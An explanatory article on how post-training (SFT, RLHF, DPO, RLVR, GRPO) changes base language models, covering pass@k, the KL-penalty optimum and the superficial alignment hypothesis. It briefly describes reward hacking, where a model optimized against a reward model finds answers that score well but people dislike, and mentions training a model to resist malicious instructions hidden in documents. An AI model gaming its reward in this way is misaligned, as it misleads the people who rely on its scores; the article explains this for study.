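# When alignment fine-tuning gives a language model capabilities its base model lacked

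## What is a base model, and what does alignment fine-tuning do to it?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into the assistant or software agent that the public uses. Alignment fine-tuning is post-training meant to make the model do what people want. Developers do this by showing the model good answers, collecting judgements of which answers are better, or rewarding the model for results.

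Post-trained models are often better than their base models at reasoning, using tools, and completing longer tasks. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the base model already had these abilities and tuning makes them appear reliably, while others think tuning can create new ones. To understand the experiments on both sides, readers need to know what each kind of training does to the model.

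### Pretraining

Pretraining works on tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text, but a network that predicts well across web pages, textbooks and program code has to learn a good deal of grammar, facts and methods. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a model with 550 billion weights, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the largest share of them from web text.

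A base model only continues the text in its prompt. If the prompt is a question, the continuation may be an answer or another question, since either may follow a question on the web. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests for explanations to a six-year-old, first of gravity, then of relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable continuation if the text is a worksheet. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, began its reply to the same prompt with "People went to the moon".

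Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a later example, in which a base model and a tuned model both received the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model's continuation ran on into calendar trivia about the year 2009, of the kind found on reference websites. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

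Neither example shows that the base model lacked the knowledge. The list of further questions shows that GPT-3 did not treat the prompt as a request, but it might still have been able to explain the moon landing. Much of the difficulty in measuring what tuning adds arises because a base model can fail to answer a question even when it has the knowledge.

### Learning from demonstrations

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on example prompts paired with good responses. Normally only the response tokens count toward the loss. The model learns to respond to a question with an answer in the appropriate form.

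The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. SFT datasets have since become much larger. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used nine million examples from 17 public datasets for *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. They regard SFT as a stage that builds capability, not as a warm-up.

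Other language models wrote many of those nine million responses, and NVIDIA also had models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions for its SFT data. Some of these models had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT on their responses can pass on what they learned from it. As a result, "SFT" in a 2026 paper may refer to a much stronger form of training than it did in 2022.

### Learning from preferences

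Demonstrations are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains the model using such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.
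2. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number for an answer, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other.
3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this step carried no human labels.
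4. A penalty, subtracted from the score, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. A language model optimized hard enough against the reward model will find answers that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best balance between reward and drift has an exact mathematical form, which depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

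Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to get it to follow instructions, so some of the gain was available without fine-tuning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer and adjusts the language model so that the preferred one gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO measures both changes in probability against the starting model, which serves the same purpose as the drift penalty. It usually learns from a fixed set of pairs rather than from new answers the model generates during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, calls DPO a cheaper descendant of RLHF and notes that developers often skip preference training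 when they want a model for reasoning or agent work.

### Learning from checked results

For tasks whose answers a program can check, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program scores each response by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) chooses RLVR over RLHF for these tasks because it doesn't require training a reward model, whose errors might overwhelm the signal.

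*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop of sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights towards the better ones. A common algorithm for the adjustment is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem and four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO also scales these differences by the spread of the group's scores. The update then makes the four correct attempts more likely, token by token, and the twelve wrong ones less likely, but the score does not identify which step made an attempt succeed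 or fail.

If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Chang and colleagues, who used a relative of GRPO with sixteen attempts per prompt for maths and science, therefore kept only groups with an average score above zero and no higher than 0.8. As the model improved, it began to occasionally solve problems it had always failed, and those problems came into use. They also ran this stage without the drift penalty that RLHF made standard, relying on a tight cap on each update, so reward training does not always include that penalty.

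The dispute about new abilities begins with groups of attempts that all fail and so provide no training signal. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Clay and colleagues accept this for all-or-nothing rewards but not for rewards that give accurate partial credit.

### Why "alignment" has no clear edge

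These algorithms are not specific to alignment. The same update can make a polite answer, a refusal, a correct proof or a working software fix more likely, depending only on which outputs get high scores.

Sorting by training method doesn't separate alignment from capability, because developers also use checked results to train for safety and preferences to train for task performance. NVIDIA's main RLVR run for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* covered maths, programming, web search and office work together with safety and chat. NVIDIA also trained a specialist version of the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, basing the reward on an automatic check of whether the model had made the tool call the attacker wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, on requests to brainstorm, summarise and answer questions, so their alignment reward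 largely rewarded doing tasks well.

The vocabulary is similarly imprecise. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI, and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said then that its "post-training alignment process" improved both factuality and behaviour.

From here on, alignment fine-tuning therefore includes both preference training and reward training. Every result below includes which of the two the researchers used and what they rewarded, because both matter.

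### A recipe from 2026

InstructGPT was trained in three steps, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a much longer process. NVIDIA began with two rounds of SFT, the second with documents of up to 512,000 tokens, and then did a large RLVR run using a version of GRPO with sixteen attempts per prompt. Meanwhile, it trained more than ten specialist versions of the model, including ones for software engineering, search and chat, each on its own mixture of demonstrations and rewards.

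NVIDIA then briefly gave the main model more SFT, using the specialists' data, to prepare it for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which combines the specialists' skills in the main model. In this method, the main model attempts a task, and the relevant specialist, called the teacher, scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. Afterwards NVIDIA trained new specialists from the improved model and distilled again. The scores after each stage, in per cent, are as follows.

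| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After first distillation | After second distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
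| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The search score triples after SFT, while the contest programming score barely changes because it was already 85.5 after SFT. This series of scores starts after SFT, so it doesn't show how much of that 85.5 the base model could have reached. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 50.0 with five worked examples in its prompt and the model after RLVR scored 85.0, but the test conditions differed.

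Distillation closed most of the gap to the specialists on tasks with tools, but only 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that the method works when the main model already produces attempts close to the teacher's, and works poorly when the teacher's lead comes from training data the main model never saw. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the all-fail problem in reward training.

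With a recipe like this, it is hard to say when tuning starts. NVIDIA's pretraining data already included SFT-style examples in code, science and general subjects, as well as synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In a trial on a related base model, adding such questions raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. The base model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is even further from a model trained only on raw text. NVIDIA started from an earlier base model, trained it to imitate a larger one for a trillion tokens, and then trained it on code repositories and records of software agents at work. With the same SFT applied afterwards, that last stage raised the success rate on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 6.4% to 10.4%.

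The phrase "after tuning" is just as vague. Chang and colleagues ran eight stages, starting with SFT, moving through maths, code, instructions and three kinds of agent work, and ending with RLHF. They put the rewards that are hardest to game first and the preference judge last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also ends its reward training with RLHF. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, three had SFT after reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual order, two had SFT without reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no SFT. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications. A test score therefore applies to one saved version of a model, taken at one point in a long sequence. Many experiments also start from a model that has already had instruction training, and the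 capabilities that model lacks may differ from those its base model lacked.

Computing power is also shifting to the later stages. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

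How much this training adds matters for three practical questions. The first is whether aligning a model reduces its performance, a loss known as the alignment tax, or improves it. The second is whether researchers and regulators can keep assuming that alignment tuning makes a model safer without making it more capable. The third is how well the results apply to the released model when developers test an unfinished version for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

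## What does it mean to say that a base model lacks a capability?

Whether tuning adds a capability depends on what we mean by saying the base model lacked it. A base model can fail a test because it does not treat the prompt as a request, because it succeeds only rarely, because it has the necessary skills but cannot combine them, or because it lacks some of those skills. A single test score isn't enough to tell which of these is the reason.

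### Four kinds of failure

GPT-3's reply to the moon-landing prompt is a failure of format, which a few examples in the prompt or a little tuning can often fix. Much of what reward training does may also be a change of format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked patterns of activity inside several models during training. These patterns, called features, correspond to recognisable properties of the text. The changes were small and mostly affected formatting features in the late layers. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from reward training.

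Other models answer in the right form but are rarely correct. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave a small starting model a task called "dice" from a collection of generated puzzles. It solved none of the problems on the first attempt, 54% within 2,048 attempts, and all of them within 8,192. Someone who tried each problem once would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

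A model may also be able to do every step of a task and still never complete it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring the steps and the complete solution separately. The researcher tests a step by supplying the intermediate result, naming the next operation and checking whether the model carries it out. The researcher then tests whether the model can combine steps by giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it finishes. If the model passes the step tests and this help sharply raises its success rate, the difficulty is probably in combining the steps.

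If the model fails those tests too, it may lack the skills, and it probably needs new training data before training with rewards can help much. But failing a test of one step doesn't prove the skill is missing. Qu trained small models that sometimes used an operation correctly within a full solution but almost always got it wrong in isolation. A researcher may also have divided the task into the wrong steps.

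### Why "never" has to mean "not within this budget"

A base model can lack a capability and still have some chance of showing it, because of how language models compute probabilities. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since *e* to any finite power is above zero, every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too.

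Unless the generation settings cut off the least likely tokens, even a network with random weights gives a positive probability to a correct proof of a hard theorem that fits within the length limit. By the strict definition, then, an untrained network could already prove the theorem.

Many of these probabilities are too small to matter in practice. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one half, the chance of producing that exact text is about 6 in 10⁶¹. Other wordings of the solution raise the total probability of producing it, but that total can still be negligible. Saying that a model "lacks" an ability is therefore useful only relative to a budget, which includes the number and length of attempts, the generation settings and any search.

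Sampling cannot distinguish a zero probability of success from a very small one, as Qu notes, but repeated failures put an upper limit on that probability. If all *n* independent attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.037% for 8,192 failures, or roughly one success in 2,700 attempts.

### Pass@k

Researchers usually state the budget as a number of attempts, *k*. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so:

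pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Researchers have to estimate *p* from a sample of attempts. Putting the measured success rate straight into the formula gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator instead. The researcher makes *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates:

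pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n* without repeats, all fail. Suppose four of sixteen attempts are right and *k* is 4. There are 495 ways to pick four of the twelve failures and 1,820 ways to pick any four attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%. The simpler method gives 68%.

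Pass@k can be very different from the success rate on one attempt:

| Success rate per attempt | k = 16 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts would look incapable of solving it after a few tries, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reward training mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. The main evidence for this view comes from comparisons at large *k*, where *k* is the number of attempts allowed.

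### The guessing problem

A program that picks at random from 1,000 possible answers also has a success rate of 0.1%, and it has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the test checks only the final answer, a model can therefore get a high pass@k without reasoning.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. The starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 answers would reach 97% after only 100 attempts. The model's score is therefore very weak evidence that it could do the problems.

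Researchers deal with guessing in several ways. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, because larger budgets give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. This limit also hides rare abilities, since a model with a 0.2% success rate has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It uses another language model to judge the reasoning, so its measure depends on that model's accuracy.

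Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability directly with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As *k* grows, model A's pass@k approaches 100% while model B's stays at 50%. But at τ = 0.8, model A's Cover@τ is zero and model B's is 50%.

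The threshold mattered a lot in these experiments. On five kinds of maths problem different from those in training, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After reward training with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Most of the starting model's successes were too unreliable to be of much use to someone who asks only once.

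### How far a reward can raise a rare success

The exact formula for the best balance between reward and drift shows how far training can raise a rare success. Let *p*₀ be the starting model's distribution over responses, *q* the tuned model's, and *R*(*x*, *y*) the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*. The training aims to maximise:

average *R*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀)

The KL term is the drift penalty, and β sets its strength. The distribution that maximises this is:

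*q*\*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective for each prompt gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(*q* ‖ *q*\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when *q* = *q*\*.

The tuned model's probability of giving a response is thus proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

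Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a model starts out right 0.2% of the time, its odds rise from 1 to 499 to about 44 to 1, a success rate of about 98%. If another model starts out right one time in a billion, its success rate rises only to about 0.002%. Most users would say that neither model could do the task before tuning, and that tuning taught it only to the first.

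The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. Wu and colleagues show that pass@k therefore cannot fall for any *k* under the formula. But when they compared trained models with their starting models, more problems dropped out of reach than came within reach, so actual training departs from the formula in ways that affect pass@k.

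### Where actual training departs from the formula

The formula accounts for every possible response, but the model is trained only on the responses it samples. At a success rate of 0.2%, a group of sixteen attempts has about a 3% chance of containing a success. At one in a billion, it would take around 60 million groups, on average, to get one success.

Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation, to test how the result depends on how often a model produces it at the start. A model that started at 3.52% reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached 10.0%, one at 0.31% reached 0.71%, and one at zero stayed there. The models also differed in size. However, when the researchers first used SFT to raise the 0.31% model's rate to 7.96%, reward training took it to 92.5%, which suggests that its low starting rate was the main obstacle.

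A smaller β weakens the penalty and allows larger changes. At β = 0.04, the formula would raise the probability of even the one-in-a-billion answer to about 99%. As β approaches zero, the tuned model behaves more and more like the starting model with all its wrong answers removed.

If β is exactly zero, however, the objective no longer favours any particular mix of correct answers, so a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that gives many. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward itself pushes models towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this. In simulations with eight very simple base models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of valid outputs approached 100% while their variety collapsed.

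Even a standard penalty gives limited protection against this. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty applies when the model produces responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but not when it stops producing valid ones. This may help explain the losses that Wu and colleagues measured.

Some limits on drift also remain without the penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, and the PPO algorithm already limits how much each step changes the model.

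GRPO recalculates its scores as the model improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses how this affects training with an all-or-nothing reward. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, so the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the current success rate. The gap is about 22 when *p* is 0.2%, and 2 when *p* is 50%. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes much more strongly than a plain reward of 1 would, provided they appear in the sample. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above its starting rate.

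Developers can also measure drift from a different model. In one phase of its experiments, *ARMOR* used the current best model as the reference instead of the original one. If each round starts from the previous round's optimum, the gains multiply. At β = 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer would rise to 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and over 99.9% after three. So a penalty that tightly limits each round may not limit the whole run, although the first round would still have to find a success.

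The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some prompts can improve its answers to others. Qu trained a small Gemma model on puzzles that required several operations on a string of digits. Before reward training, the model failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, and it solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. After reward training, it succeeded on about 48% of attempts at the test problems. The few successes on training problems were evidently enough to teach it something that helped on the test problems.

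### Elicitation and creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines terms for these differences. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a stated budget of attempts, tokens and search. Capability elicitation makes a behaviour already in that set more likely or more reliable, while capability creation adds a new behaviour to the set.

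They describe four regimes:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training examples cover it well. Tuning makes it stable. Much instruction following and formatting belongs here.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare but turns up in a large enough sample. A reward or a filter can pick it out, and the resulting jump in test scores can look like a new ability.
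- In barrier-crossing discovery, success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling does not reliably get there. Search, rewards for partial progress, tools or feedback from an environment may help.
- In unsupported regimes, neither the model's own attempts nor the training examples contain the behaviour. The model needs new information or a different learning process.

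The training method does not determine which regime applies. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can bring new behaviours within reach, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only reweight existing ones. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can be involved in creating capabilities, but they credit the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward. They also argue that a fair comparison would run SFT on the successful samples that the reward selected, instead of on ordinary demonstrations.

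Li and Liu's distinction between creation and elicitation is useful but depends heavily on how many attempts the model is allowed. A behaviour with a 0.2% success rate is probably out of reach with sixteen attempts and probably within reach with 1,024, so the same training could count as creation in the first case and elicitation in the second. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator. They also define their unsupported regime by a probability of zero, which a softmax almost never gives, so that regime has to be a practical limit.

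Qu's Gemma result raises a further difficulty. Before training, the model did not solve the test problems in 64 attempts, and afterward it solved them in far fewer. This is creation by Li and Liu's definition. But the training used an ordinary all-or-nothing reward, with no tools, added search or partial credit, and it worked by reinforcing rare successes on other problems. The result looks like tail reweighting on the training problems and creation on the test problems.

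*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, which measures how much information a model has to absorb in training. During training, the researcher records how poorly the model predicts each answer before learning from it, then adds up how much worse these predictions are than the finished model's average on new examples. The total, in bits, is the excess description length.

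Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 examples, and both start with a prediction error of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5. If one drops straight to 0.5 after ten examples, it has absorbed about 15 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000, it has absorbed about 750. The difference suggests that the first model already had the ability and that the second had to learn it in training, even though their errors before training were the same.

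The measure depends on the training algorithm, and it does not transfer directly to reward training because it applies to learning from labelled examples. Learning an answer format can also produce rapid improvement early on, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### From one in a million to nine in ten

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in a million attempts before fine-tuning and nine times in ten afterwards. Whether this counts as a new capability depends partly on who is asking.

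A scientist would want to know how the base model produced its rare successes. The increase alone does not show that the model learned a new method, since the formula allows a change of this size at β = 0.0625. If the rare successes used the same sound reasoning as the tuned model's, tuning elicited a method the model already had. But one in a million is also the success rate of random guessing among a million answers. If the early successes were guesses and the tuned model reasons correctly on new problems, it has learned something. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so the scientist would have to read the successful attempts and test the tuned model on new problems.

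For a user who asks once, or even a hundred times, the capability is new. But a user who can make attempts cheaply and check them automatically, as with a computer-checked proof, could already have used it before tuning. At one cent per attempt, the first success would cost about $10,000 on average before tuning and about a cent afterwards. Using the capability this way is harder for long tasks, because the chance of an error builds up with each step and every attempt costs more.

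A safety evaluator should treat the capability as new in the released model but possibly already present in the untuned one. Testing the untuned model with 8,192 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of producing even one success at something the tuned model does routinely. Donoway and colleagues warn that if the ability is latent, people with limited resources may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. This matters most when the weights are public, because the developer cannot control who tunes the model.

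## Does training on human preferences add abilities, or only change style?

A base model and a chatbot differ most visibly in how they answer. The chatbot replies to the question, puts its points in order and apologises when it refuses. In 2023 several researchers argued that this style was nearly all that tuning taught. If they were right, a little tuning should work about as well as a lot, and a good prompt should make a base model answer about as well as its tuned version. Both predictions held up well on open-ended questions, but less well on maths and on tasks that take many steps.

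### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the view that alignment mainly changes style. Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that alignment tuning mostly teaches style. The researchers tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning with no preference training. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003,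 an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

That last comparison is the most informative, since OpenAI's models had different base models and LIMA's results against them therefore reflect differences in pretraining as well as in tuning. But it still shows only which answers evaluators preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, later objected that such tests mostly measure conversation, where a cosmetic change of style can make a large difference.

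### Imitating tuning with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens that differed expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

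Next they tried to get the same effect without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, adds about 1,000 tokens of general instructions and three example answers to the base model's prompt. The examples are written like a chatbot's answers, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a short summary. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, averaged 3.33 with a plain prompt and 4.74 with URIAL. Meta's tuned version, trained with both SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. For the smaller Llama 2 7B, the tuned version scored slightly higher than the base model with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33.

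The token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had already started well, and because the count treats all tokens as equally important. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to add up a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model wrote the correct total, $694. A base model adjusted to copy the tuned model's style set out the same steps but got one digit of the total wrong, writing $894.

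Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, maths and interactive agents might still need tuning, and their prompted models were weak at coding and maths. They also suggested that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that on MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots, URIAL still trailed instruction tuning, especially with more capable base models.

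Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied open-ended questions, where the hypothesis has held up best. On a set of controversial yes-or-no questions, the tuned Llama 2 7B wrote answers about eleven times as long as the base model's. The base model usually took one side, while the tuned model more often presented both. A single tuned answer also tended to combine useful points that the base model spread across several answers.

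They then gave base models example answers and hints about content. The base models' answers were as similar to a tuned model's answers as the tuned model's answers were to one another. This is good evidence that the base models could produce the content without tuning. But the hints included some of what a good answer should contain, which an ordinary user would not know in advance. The researchers had also removed most coding and rewriting tasks from one of their two question sets, because those tasks have narrower solutions.

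### What happens on maths problems

Raghavendra and colleagues chose tasks with answers that they could mark right or wrong. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, covering maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

*P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples, and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the score does not level off early once the model has learned the format.

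To find out what Llama 3 8B learned from the extra examples, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the model's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew.

They also tuned the same base model once on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and once on 1,000 maths examples. The first model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the prompt from the LIMA experiments, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. Preference training on those judgements would have rewarded the less accurate model. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o usually preferred the more accurate model's answers.

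Another of their experiments used 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. With the relevant event in its prompt, the base model correctly answered 34% of two-step questions about the news. A copy tuned on older two-step questions, which contained none of these facts, correctly answered 71%. Tuning had improved the model's use of information in its prompt, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

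These experiments used only SFT, so they test the hypothesis without testing preference training.

Chen and colleagues studied Llama 2 models that Meta had tuned on human preferences. They took the base versions, froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal results into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate Meta's tuned models. They treated any improvement as superficial because the earlier layers hadn't changed. Retraining the last layer recovered all of the tuned models' gains on tests of harmful and toxic answers, but on average only 58% of their gains on GSM8K, a set of math problems. At 13 billion parameters, the base model solved 6.6% of the problems, the base model with the retrained layer solved 22.6%, and Meta's tuned model solved 32.4%.

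Some of the remaining gap may also come from format. Adding URIAL's three examples to the prompt raised the same base model's score from 6.6% to 17.7% without changing its weights. A change confined to the last layer is also only one possible definition of "superficial".

### How much information does tuning add?

By 2026 the dispute had become partly one about words. If "superficial" means that a few examples bring a model to its best possible score, the power law counts against the hypothesis. If it means that a few examples bring a large improvement, the same data support it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model:

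*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the minimum length of *P* such that *P*, using θ, scores at least δ on *T*

Here *T* is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and *P* is the program. The program can contain a prompt, examples to tune on, or a set of changes to the weights. It must include any data it uses, in compressed form, but standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that pretrained models make short programs possible for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

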